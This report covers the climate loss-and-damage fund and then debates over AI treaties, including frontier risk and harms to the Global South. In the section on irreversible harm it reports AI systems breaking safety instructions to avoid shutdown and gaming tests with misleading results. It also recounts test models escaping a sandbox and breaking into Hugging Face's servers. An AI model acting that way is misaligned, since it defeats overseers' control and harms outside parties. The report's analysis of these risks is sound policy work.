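The choice of host caused one of the longest arguments. Developed countries wanted the World Bank, which they said would get the fund running faster and attract more money. Developing countries feared that the Bank would weaken the fund's accountability to the COP. They accepted the Bank as interim host for four years, until COP33, on 11 conditions. One was that governments could receive money directly, without going through a development bank or UN agency, although the Bank's usual rules for such funds did not allow this.

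The World Bank's involvement has not sped the fund up much. The board spent most of 2024 on hosting agreements, rules of procedure and the choice of a director. It did not agree until April 2026 that money could go straight into a government's budget, according to the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*. At the same meeting, it launched a scheme to help governments prepare their requests. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that this scheme had stalled by July because of friction over the Bank's role.

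The Dubai decision kept all contributions voluntary. It "urges" developed countries to provide support, invites them to take the lead and encourages others to contribute. Climate Funds Update compares this with the 2011 founding text of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for emission cuts and adaptation. Under that text, the fund "will receive financial inputs from developed country Parties". The loss-and-damage fund also has no target size. Developing countries had asked for a fund able to commit at least $100 billion a year, but developed countries replied that the committee had no mandate to discuss the amount.

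In April 2025 the board agreed on a start-up phase, the Barbados Implementation Modalities, with $250 million for grants of between $5 million and $20 million. At least half must go to small island states and the Least Developed Countries. The board began accepting requests on 1 December 2025, for six months (Daily Tribune, 2025). Climate Funds Update thinks this looks much like the project-by-project lending and grant-making of older climate funds, since $20 million is too little for a national programme.

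### Pledges, payments and requests

Governments pledged about $661 million at COP28, $112 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025. By October 2026 the total stood at just over $820 million, though the figure varies because countries pledge in their own currencies. Italy, France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates each promised roughly $100 million, together about half the total. The United States promised $17.5 million.

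A pledge becomes money in two steps. The contributor signs an agreement with the World Bank and then pays, often over several years. By February 2026 Germany and the United States had paid in full and France had paid about half. The Emirates had paid $15 million, and Italy had not signed an agreement. Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, an account of the July board meeting for Third World Network, gives the position at 7 July:

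| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Available to the fund | 474 million |
| Signed but not yet received | 128 million |
| Pledged but not signed | 197 million |
| Set aside for start-up grants, after the July meeting | 342 million |
| Requested by developing countries | 2.8 billion |

A little under 60% of the pledged money had therefore arrived, counting $26.7 million in promissory notes, which are written promises to pay on request. Richard Sherman, a South African board member and former co-chair, warned his colleagues against spending money they did not have. The French member and the World Bank replied that such notes are legally binding and as good as cash. Sherman had some reason to worry, because Britain had halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund earlier in the year.

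The 176 requests average $15.9 million each, according to the consultancy E Co. At that average, the $342 million would pay for 21 of them. If every government paid its pledge in full and the fund had no running costs, it could pay for about 50.

In July the board raised the start-up money from $250 million to the current $342 million, using money the fund already held. After the increase and related fees, about $96 million remained for new decisions. (Palmuu writes "less than a million", which appears to be a mistake, since the article's other figures give $96.5 million.) The World Bank expected another $48 million in 2026, $55 million in 2027 and $26 million in 2028, apparently all from agreements already signed. The board's co-chairs warned that the fund could run out of capital by the end of 2027.

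At the same meeting, the board agreed on the first stage of a fundraising strategy. Developed countries wanted the board to "encourage" new contributions, while developing countries wanted it to "urge" them, the word used in the Dubai decision. Developing countries got the wording they wanted, but developed countries rejected their proposal for a pledging conference in 2026.

The board had also hoped to approve its first grants in July, but nearly 100 requests arrived on the last day for applications, and the secretariat could not assess them in time. The board postponed the first package to its tenth meeting, originally planned for 10 December 2026 in Manila. The Kathmandu Post's *Climate loss and damage fund moves to consider urgent support for Nepal* (2026) quotes an official who expected an earlier date. At the start of December, the board had not yet decided on any of the 176 requests.

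Estimates of what developing countries need are far larger than the requests. Climate Funds Update gives two ranges and credits both to the same 2023 study by Richards and colleagues. One is $447 billion to $894 billion a year by 2030, and the other is about $400 billion a year already, rising to as much as $670 billion by 2030. The difference shows how rough these estimates are, but even at $400 billion a year, everything governments have pledged since 2023 would cover only about 18 hours of need. Nobody expects one fund to meet the whole need, but even the $100 billion a year that developing countries asked for is more than 100 times the total pledged so far.

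### Nepal's request

On 26 August 2026 an avalanche of rock and ice in the Himalayan border region sent a flood down the Bhote Koshi and into the Trisuli valley. About 1,500 people died and more than 5,000 were still missing two months later, according to Reuters' *Nepal to get $20m from climate fund after deadly August flood* (2026). The flood affected some 60,000 people and damaged or destroyed 13 hydropower plants, along with roads, bridges and schools. Nepal's government put the damage and economic losses at $2.7 billion and later estimated that recovery and reconstruction would cost $4.7 billion.

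World Weather Attribution, a research group that studies the role of climate change in particular disasters, found in a September analysis that warming had made the slope less stable, because glacier ice and permafrost had helped to support the rock and both were melting. *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (Arasu, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes human-caused warming as a key factor in the collapse.

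Shortly after the flood, Arabinda Misra, a professor at TERI University in India, told ThePrint that it fitted a well-documented pattern of warming but that it was too early to confirm the link. Sceptics blamed geology and the recent building of homes and power plants along a dangerous river. The analysis answers the point about geology well, but it answers the point about building less well, because the reason a slope gave way does not explain why so many people lived below it. The board did not have to divide the blame, since the COP27 decision does not require attribution evidence.

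Nepal's finance and environment ministers wrote to the fund five days after the Bhotekoshi flood to ask for immediate support. The period for start-up requests had ended, and the fund had no other way to give money. Himal Press' *FRLD responds to Nepal’s request for immediate support following Bhotekoshi flood* (2026) reported on 10 September that the co-chairs had replied with sympathy and a promise to work as fast as possible.

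Nepal's government then asked for $20 million, the most that a country can request for a single project. Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) quotes Raju Pandit Chhetri, one of the country's climate negotiators, who said the money was for the immediate response and would be "a peanut" if Nepal tried to rebuild with it. So the size of the request reflects the fund's limit, and we can infer little from it about what Nepal needed.

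Nepal also called the money "compensation", though developing states had given up that claim to get the fund. Misra described the word as a political and moral framing, so Nepal depended on the board's agreement.

The board held its first extraordinary meeting on 22 October, eight weeks after the flood, and provisionally set aside $21.6 million for Nepal. AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) quotes the board's Dominican co-chair, Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez, calling the outcome "truly historic". The decision released no money, although the Associated Press called it the fund's first payout. Nepal still had to submit a detailed proposal, and the board still had to approve it.

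By the end of September, Nepal had raised around $102 million from other donors at home and abroad, about five times what the fund might give. It was also borrowing to rebuild, according to The Kathmandu Post's *After Nepal’s recent disaster, it wants to test whether COP31 can deliver* (2026).

News reports put the fund's share of the cost between 0.3% and 0.7%. They mostly agree on the facts but calculate the share from different numbers. Awale explains in the Nepali Times article *Not the best climate for climate finance* that $1.6 million of the $21.6 million is for administrative costs. That is 8% on top of a $20 million grant, the same rate as the fee on the original start-up money. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026) counts the full $21.6 million, while Awale leaves out the administrative costs. Carbon Brief, writing before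 the board met, compared the $20 million request with the damage and losses instead of the cost of recovery.

| Amount | Compared with | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.6 million | $4.7 billion for recovery | 0.46%, or about 0.5% | The Kathmandu Post |
| $20 million | $4.7 billion for recovery | 0.43%, or about 0.4% | Awale |
| $20 million | $2.7 billion in damage and losses | 0.74%, or about 0.7% | Carbon Brief |
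| $20 million | $7.5 billion, damage and recovery together | 0.27%, or about 0.3% | Carbon Brief |

Awale's 0.4% is the best guide to how much of the rebuilding the grant could pay for. The lowest figure probably includes some double counting, since a ruined bridge is part of the damage and its replacement is part of the recovery. $20 million shared equally among the 60,000 people affected would come to about $333 each.

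### The loss-and-damage talks at COP31

COP31 opened less than three weeks after the board's decision on Nepal. The COP can give the fund guidance every year, and developing countries came asking for a way for the fund to pay quickly after a disaster and for stronger language about who should supply the money. The fullest account is by Hong, writing for Third World Network, which supports the developing countries' position.

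The EU, Canada, Britain and New Zealand at first opposed giving the fund any guidance. The EU said the Dubai decision already provided enough, and New Zealand thought it premature to add more before the board had approved any requests. Bangladesh, speaking for the Least Developed Countries, replied that the flood had shown both the fund's potential and its limits.

An early draft asked the board to prioritize procedures for rapid payment and to consider triggers, meaning measurable signs of an extreme event that would allow payment. China also wanted a deadline, so that the next disaster would not require another extraordinary meeting. China asked whether the board would judge emergency requests by the same standards as ordinary ones. The EU objected that singling out rapid payment was "micro-managing" the board.

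The officials chairing the talks removed the passage despite concerns from the Least Developed Countries, Colombia, the Philippines and a group of Latin American states. The adopted text welcomes the October meeting and encourages the board to draw lessons from its response when it designs the fund's long-term model. The board could cite this text in support of a rapid-payment scheme, but the text does not require it to create one.

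Developing countries did worse in the dispute about money. They preferred a paragraph calling on developed countries to provide "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". The draft of 17 November used milder language, recognising the importance of "adequate and predictable resources" without naming a contributor. The Arab Group asked to cite the paragraph of the Dubai decision that urges developed countries to pay. The EU and Canada resisted, and the Arab Group said it was puzzled that a sentence everyone had accepted three years earlier was now so sensitive.

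The final text appeared on 22 November, in the confused last hours when the wider Antalya pact also collapsed, and it omitted even the reference to adequate and predictable resources. Hong calls this a huge compromise by developing countries. The omission has little legal effect, because the fund's governing instrument still refers to the need for "new, additional, predictable and adequate financial resources". But developed countries' refusal to repeat a general statement they had already accepted suggests that they were not preparing large new pledges. Carbon Brief's summary of the conference listed support for countries struck by disasters among the fairly limited or procedural outcomes.

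### A token or a precedent

Campaigners mostly regard the fund as a token. Harjeet Singh of Fill The Fund said that Nepal needed billions and the fund was responding only with millions. Brandon Wu of ActionAid USA told the Associated Press that the response showed the "utter inadequacy" of support from rich countries. The funding figures support their view. New pledges fell in both years after COP28, and development aid from the main donor countries fell by 23% in 2025, with cuts by the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Japan. The American withdrawal from the UNFCCC will cost the fund little of its existing support, since the United States supplied about 2% of the pledges, but it makes a larger American contribution much less likely.

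Several Nepali officials saw the October decision as a precedent. Manjeet Dhakal, who advises the chair of the Least Developed Countries group, called it symbolic but thought it would matter in the long term because it was the fund's first decision to help a particular country. Maheshwar Dhakal, a Nepali official who works with the fund on the group's behalf, called it a message of hope for developing countries. Both men had an interest in presenting the outcome as a success, but their view has some support. The fund had no procedure for emergencies in August, and by October its board had accepted a request outside the normal period. Governments can now receive grants in their own budgets, and with 176 written requests, demand is hard to dispute.

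Awale writes that some board members had reservations about the grant and said it should not set a precedent for other countries' pending claims. The COP31 text likewise describes it as a pilot. These members may have been thinking of the fund's balance. If Nepal's money comes out of the $96 million that was uncommitted in July, about $75 million is left, enough for three more grants of the same size before more money comes in.

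For these reasons the fund's procedures look more like a precedent, but its finances look more like a token gesture. Singh's campaign wants a permanent rapid-response facility, which would solve the problem of delay but not the shortage of money, and could use up the money sooner. Without compulsory contributions, which developed countries have resisted since 1991, the fund can grow only if governments decide to give more. Their first formal opportunity is a replenishment, a round of new pledges that the fund is supposed to hold every four years. It will start in 2027 at the earliest. In July the board asked its co-chairs to present a timetable and options for speeding it up at the December meeting.

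## The case for centring AI agreements on frontier catastrophe

The climate regime has fallen short on its original task of cutting emissions as well as on damage. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, took the shortfall on emissions as a warning for AI. When he wrote, warming over the previous twelve months had just passed the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit, and he urged governments to start work on binding AI agreements before they lost as much time again. People who want those agreements to centre on frontier catastrophe share his urgency. They would limit the most dangerous systems first and leave most other AI problems to national governments and existing bodies. The British government planned the first AI summit in 2023 on roughly these lines, but later meetings have covered much more.

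### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

That first summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government chose two dangers from a much longer list. These were misuse, such as a biological attack or cyberattack aided by frontier AI, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government acknowledged misinformation, bias and mass automation, but thought existing international processes and national governments should deal with them. It kept attendance to about 100 people. Critics such as Lehuedé objected that the agenda ignored harm AI was already doing elsewhere.

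Discussion at the Bletchley summit went somewhat beyond the programme. According to the chair's statement from the UK government, participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but also discussed AI's wider effects on society. The countries at the summit commissioned the series of expert assessments that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

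In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke traces how the agenda changed after that. In Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the EU committed to a network of AI safety institutes. The Paris summit of February 2025 turned towards investment and adoption, and also covered AI's use of energy and water. The United States and Britain did not sign its declaration. India used its summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, to give more of a voice to developing countries, loosely called the Global South.

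The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, had the widest agenda. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, its mandate is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and close digital divides. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations came from 163 countries. In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

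The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That is awkward for supporters of a narrow agenda, because only governments can sign a treaty. Oweke sees early signs that the 2027 summit in Switzerland will return to safety and security.

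### The argument

The case for a narrow regime has four premises:

1. Some harms from frontier AI would be global and irreversible.
2. Preventing them requires binding limits on a small number of developers and states.
3. Governments can agree on those limits sooner if they do not negotiate about everything else at the same time.
4. National law and other international bodies can handle the remaining harms.

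The British government emphasised this case in 2023 but sought voluntary measures from companies. Perlo calls for binding rules, as do lawyers such as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI.

### Harm that nobody could undo

No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so the evidence is indirect. Much of it is in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which 40 experts from all the UN's regions prepared for the Geneva meeting. They found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better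 at recognising a test and producing misleading results. The length of the software tasks they can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in a press release from the United Nations (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or when used maliciously. This is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will. People accept many technologies without such a guarantee, but aircraft and medicines go through rigorous independent testing, and the panel found nothing comparable for AI.

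Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model is also irreversible. According to the UK government's summary of one of the Bletchley roundtables, participants pointed out that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, even if it proves dangerous. A mistake in one country can therefore reach every other country, although the amount of damage still depends on defences.

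钟言 (2026) describes a July 2026 incident that showed how control can fail, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), written for the website of Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safety restrictions to see everything they could do, but it did not allow them direct internet access. The models broke out of their isolated environment and worked out that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold material about the test. They then got into its servers and collected information.

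OpenAI called this an unprecedented cybersecurity incident and said the models had been too focused on their goal. That explanation is plausible, since the test involved breaking into systems. The incident is therefore poor evidence that AI systems want to escape. It is better evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain a model even while testing it for dangerous abilities, and that outsiders may be harmed. But because the break-in hit one company, it supports the claim that developers lack reliable control much more than the claim that the resulting harm would be global and irreversible.

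Chinese official writing now also includes the larger fear of AI catastrophe. In November 2026 Qiushi published 青原's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), which states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway improvement in AI, they might develop goals that humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网 (2026), repeated the passage in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*.

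A narrow regime would need China, so this language matters. But the essay lists the danger alongside deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and then turns to the gap between rich and poor countries. Another article on 求是网, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust. Under that plan, limits on frontier AI would come later.

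### Limits on a few developers

Very few organisations can build frontier models. In 2025, according to the United Nations panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The two countries accounted for 88% of the total and had 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters. Parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated, and one company holds at least 80% of the world market in each of AI chip design (NVIDIA), the production of the most advanced chips (TSMC) and the machines that print them (ASML).

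Frontier AI is concentrated in fewer countries than greenhouse gas emissions are, which is one of the clearest differences between AI and climate change. A treaty between the United States and China could cover most of today's AI frontier, whereas a climate treaty that left out India, Russia and Brazil would miss a large share of emissions. Perlo thinks those three countries are unlikely ever to matter as much to frontier AI as they do to emissions.

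Supporters want the limits to be binding because developers now largely set their own. Leading companies have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define the thresholds themselves, without external verification. Each also has a commercial reason to release a model if it thinks a rival will. American policy leaves this mostly unchanged. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule, much as a government can give nothing to the loss-and-damage fund.

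Druzin and colleagues try to find the obligation in existing law, starting from the precautionary principle, which environmental lawyers often invoke. Under this principle, states should not put off preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain if delay could have irreversible consequences. Druzin and colleagues argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it requires states to act against the risk of extinction. They concede that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals directly with extinction risk. Even if the argument is right, a general duty to regulate would not determine which models to restrict, so states would still have to negotiate the limits.

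If capabilities become cheaper as fast as Bernardi and colleagues expect, the two governments would eventually also need the cooperation of countries that did not help write their treaty.

### Whether a narrow agreement would come faster

Perlo's history of the COPs is mostly about delay. Governments held their first big environmental conference in Stockholm in 1972 but did not agree on the climate convention until 1992. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and many other countries missed their targets under it. Years of road maps and non-binding declarations followed. The Paris Agreement came only at the 21st COP, and its central provisions on emissions are not binding.

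If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, a process like that will finish too late. Perlo therefore wanted governments to begin serious discussions on binding agreements at the summit after Paris, and to draft text they could use once severe risks became concrete. India hosted that summit in New Delhi and had other priorities.

Perlo's account is a good argument for starting early but a weaker one for a narrow agenda. He blames Kyoto's failure largely on the exemption of developing countries, including China, from emission cuts. American politicians objected that their economy would suffer while China went on burning coal. This dispute over who had to cut would have arisen even if the negotiators had discussed only emissions. An AI treaty confined to frontier catastrophe could fail in the same way if Washington or Beijing thought the other had better terms. Perlo would also let a binding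 agreement cover ways to "adapt to" advanced AI.

The British government said its summit needed a "small and focused discussion" to meet its objectives. That makes sense for two days of talks among 100 people, but a treaty has to be ratified and then enforced for years, and states excluded from the negotiations may be less willing to help with either.

A private discussion among AI policy specialists in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, lends some support to narrow deals. The participants expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. On this view, a small agreement between the two powers would help the wider talks progress.

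Chinese writers agree that the current process is too slow but explain it differently. 青原 complains that a single global standard can take years to negotiate. In 2026, flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and conflicting national rules on reporting such flaws delayed the response. 青原 blames this partly on fragmentation and accuses "individual countries" of forming exclusive clubs that bypass the UN and the Global South. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, likewise proposes a framework centred on the UN that would combine safety with equal access to AI. If these writers are right, a separate treaty on frontier AI would add to the fragmentation, but that doesn't settle whether adding subjects slows a negotiation.

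### Leaving the other harms to others

Britain's 2023 plan left other AI risks to national laws and to the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and other bodies already working on them. Druzin and colleagues similarly say that regulators have dealt with privacy, consumer safety, cybersecurity and data protection but have neglected the risk of extinction. If so, the next treaty would do the most good by addressing that risk.

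Some of those other efforts have since weakened. The EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, and the G7 leaders' texts of June 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima process. Many countries were never part of these efforts. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Leaving a harm to national law is a reasonable plan for Britain, but in many of these countries it may mean nobody deals with the harm.

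### Why developing states might care about frontier AI

Weak national regulation can also be a reason to concentrate on the frontier. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that developing countries can do little about powerful AI once it exists. Users can get round a national ban with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the models may be abroad. As far as the researchers knew, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its own society. They therefore want these countries to influence the systems while companies are still developing them.

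They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable tasks, which they expected within five to ten years. They say the Global South is in danger because of what they call long-standing vulnerabilities, including weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour. Countries with these problems would find it harder to absorb a shock. The UN panel similarly attributes the Global South's exposure to AI misuse to "limited local resilience".

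The paper describes six risks:

| Risk | Why the Global South is more exposed |
|---|---|
| Economic decline | Companies in rich countries may automate work that they now send abroad |
| Deadlier armed conflict | Many countries already have armed groups, and foreign powers could supply them with AI weapons |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Courts, civil society and privacy laws are often weak |
| Manipulation | Surveys find higher trust in AI, and levels of education are lower |
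| Cultural subordination | Developers train models mostly on Western data and values |
| Mass death from AI with the wrong goals | The victims would have had little share in the benefits |

The argument gives developing states reasons of their own to want limits on frontier AI, but it only partly fits the Bletchley agenda. Mass death clearly belongs on that agenda, as do some of the dangers of armed conflict, such as new biological weapons, but the other four risks do not. A treaty that required safeguards against bioterrorism and tests for loss of control could succeed completely and still allow a company to close its call centres in India or a government to monitor its opponents. A treaty that stopped anyone from building highly capable AI would reduce all six risks at their source, but it would be much harder to get.

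Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups on highly capable AI, national policies that address it specifically, and coalitions to pressure leading companies and Western governments. They do not ask developing states to put their other concerns aside. Their paper therefore supports including frontier AI in any agreement more strongly than it supports excluding everything else.

### Acting before the science is settled

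Many people object that the worst risks are speculative, and experts disagree sharply. Perlo quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissing talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S." According to 钟言, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20% when speaking in Shanghai in 2025. Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction.

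Perlo answers with the example of climate change, where he dates a very strong scientific consensus on human responsibility to 2001, after governments had adopted the 1992 convention and the Kyoto Protocol. At the first COP in 1995, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, acknowledged the disagreements but told countries not to "close their eyes". The UN panel gives another reason to act quickly, which it calls the evidence dilemma: by the time governments have clear evidence about AI, they may no longer be able to act on it.

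The precedent shows that uncertainty need not stop governments from signing a treaty, but it is weaker as a guide to AI. Climate scientists in the early 1990s already knew that carbon dioxide traps heat and could measure its build-up in the air, though they were unsure how much warming would follow and how soon. Experts disagree about whether there is any realistic route from AI to extinction. Climate evidence also grew firmer with each IPCC report, while tests of AI may become less reliable as models learn to recognise them.

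Early climate action was not very effective either. By Perlo's own account, Kyoto failed to stem global emissions. Governments made commitments before the science was settled, but many were unwilling to bear the cost. Limits on frontier AI would probably meet more resistance because, as he concedes, the climate talks never involved the same kind of national security rivalry.

Precaution also has drawbacks for countries that hope to benefit from AI. The UN panel reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease and has saved thousands from preventable blindness. A treaty on frontier models might leave such specialised tools alone, or it might restrict the general-purpose models that later tools depend on. A health ministry would need to know which before judging whether the limits were worthwhile.

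## The case for counting the AI harms developing states already face

Abungu and colleagues wanted developing states to worry about frontier AI because it could harm them in future. Other researchers and campaigners from the same regions object that AI is already hurting people there, and that international talks on AI safety seldom count this as a safety problem.

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, bases the objection on a distinction between model risks and deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving its testers or helping someone build a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how a system is used among particular people and institutions. Her examples include credit scores that shut out informal workers, identity schemes that citizens cannot refuse and welfare software that allows no appeal. Orembo, who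 sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, accepts that concerns about model risks are legitimate, but she argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a country its testers never considered.

This complaint persists even though the summit agenda has widened since Bletchley Park. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* suggests that the summits moved towards access and investment without doing much about harm. The New Delhi declaration won 88 signatures, compared with Bletchley's 29, but its commitments on governance were voluntary and thin, and $250 billion of promised investment overshadowed them. Discussions of AI safety still often ignored targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections.

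A regime centred on catastrophes from frontier AI can leave out a harm because the regime does not cover that kind, because no single event is large enough, or because the failure becomes serious only in certain places.

### Harm outside the model

Safety tests assess what a finished model might do, not the working conditions of the people who help make it, many of whom are in Kenya. These workers label text, images and video so that AI systems can learn from them, or check content that software has flagged.

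Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame for an AI data company, according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. He then started a second job posing as various characters in sexual chats with lonely people. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and now helps run the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care. Workers in the industry often earn only a few dollars a day.

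In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), former content moderators in Nairobi described being "on the bench", which meant their employer suspended them without pay, sometimes for months, but expected them to stay available. When they worked, software scored their speed and accuracy, and the scores affected bonuses and contract renewals. One moderator from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, had to make quick decisions about footage of the war there.

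AlgorithmWatch collected these accounts through a confidential survey that it circulated on Telegram and WhatsApp. This is a sensible way to reach people who fear losing their jobs, but it cannot show how common such treatment is. Kenyan courts may establish more, though the claims before them are still allegations. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports a case over work that included training AI on data from Meta's camera glasses. An older suit against Meta and its contractor Sama, which Nothias summarises, alleges human trafficking, irregular pay and poor mental health support.

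A regime that made frontier models perfectly safe for users would not help these workers. It might even add to their load, since some of them moderate the output of AI tools, and moderators in Nairobi may have to view more distressing material to keep it from users.

A regime designed to prevent catastrophes is also poorly suited to surveillance, because a system that tracks a government's critics is working as its buyer intends. The United Nations panel found that AI has expanded the capacity to monitor whole populations.

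The evidence on job loss is weaker. The panel cites an International Monetary Fund analysis which found that jobs in emerging and developing economies were less exposed to AI than those in rich countries, but it warns that most research on the subject comes from rich countries. In Radio Generation's *Mutemi*, the Kenyan lawyer Mercy Mutemi points to the dismissal of about 1,000 data workers, which she blames on companies' practice of using people for a short time and then firing them. These dismissals are job losses within the AI industry and do not show that AI has replaced anyone.

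### Harm in small pieces

The United Nations panel reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, which are fake pictures or videos made with AI. It says the numbers are rising alarmingly.

Suppose a treaty applied to any AI incident with more than 1,000 victims. If offenders used AI to harm 1.2 million children one at a time, no incident would qualify, although the total would be 1,200 times the threshold. Supporters of a narrow regime would leave these crimes to national police, who do not appear to be keeping up, judging by the numbers.

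A fixed threshold is also unfair to small countries. An attack that killed 1,000 people would be terrible in India, but in Tuvalu it would kill about a tenth of the population.

Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, extend this reasoning to existential risk, which usually means the risk of human extinction or civilisation's permanent ruin. They object that people picture such risks as "one-hit knock-outs", like an asteroid. Drawing on work by Liu and colleagues, they argue that a disaster depends on the hazard (the dangerous event or process), exposure (whether people are in its way) and vulnerability (how badly it would hurt them). Even a modest flood can destroy a town with weak houses and no warning system. By the same logic, a society without unemployment insurance or working courts could suffer irreparable damage from AI that a richer one would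 survive. Several smaller harms might also add up to irreparable damage.

Singh and Vale's three examples are autonomous weapons (such as those a UN report described in Libya), the automation of call centres and factories, and the mining and electronic waste that AI requires. All are serious, but they do not show that any threatens the survival of a whole population. On call centres, they cite a forecast that bots could be in use 35% of the time by the end of 2021, up from less than 10% before the pandemic, and infer that large numbers of people would lose their income and perhaps their means of survival. Many workers might well lose their jobs, but a society can recover from that. Singh and Vale also shift from the survival of humanity to the survival of particular communities.

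The framework is more persuasive than these examples. If catastrophe depends on vulnerability as well as the hazard, an agreement that deals only with dangerous models leaves part of the risk it was written to reduce unaddressed. Stronger hospitals and better cyber defences would help against an engineered pandemic or an attack on a payment system, and also against more ordinary harms.

### The same error in a weaker health system

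Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) tested how well Google Translate translates medical English into Tigrinya and Amharic, another Ethiopian language. They used 500 sentences for each language, half from public health documents and half from the discharge notes a Boston hospital gives patients. Native speakers rated the translations, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

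In Tigrinya, the system consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide". One note therefore read as though the hospital had given the patient insecticide through a drip and was sending them home with more to take by mouth. An Amharic translation of an instruction to take 500 mg of amoxicillin twice a day left out the drug's name. Elsewhere, advice to put no weight on an injured limb became advice to put weight on it, and the weight change at which a patient should call the doctor went from 5 pounds to 5 kilograms, more than twice as much.

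Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences to capture a wide range of errors, so their results do not show how often Google Translate fails in ordinary use. They also tested sentences rather than following patients, so they did not document any injuries. The danger to patients is still realistic, because doctors use free translation tools when they have no interpreter.

Since the notes came from Boston, a Tigrinya speaker there could receive the same bad translation. To that extent, the harm depends on the patient's language. The country matters more for what happens after the mistake. In a well-staffed health system, a pharmacist or telephone interpreter may catch it, and a harmed patient can complain to a regulator or sue. Orembo argues that safety frameworks assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a press that exposes failures. A company's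 transparency report is much less useful where nobody can act on it.

Newer systems are better but still make dangerous mistakes. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) includes tests of Google's Gemini on Nigerian Fulfulde. Gemini turned a plain statement about how people measure mortality into "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." Its translations were still much better than those of the weakest systems, and its simplifications of medical terms were not necessarily wrong. The remaining errors may be harder to notice because they appear in fluent English.

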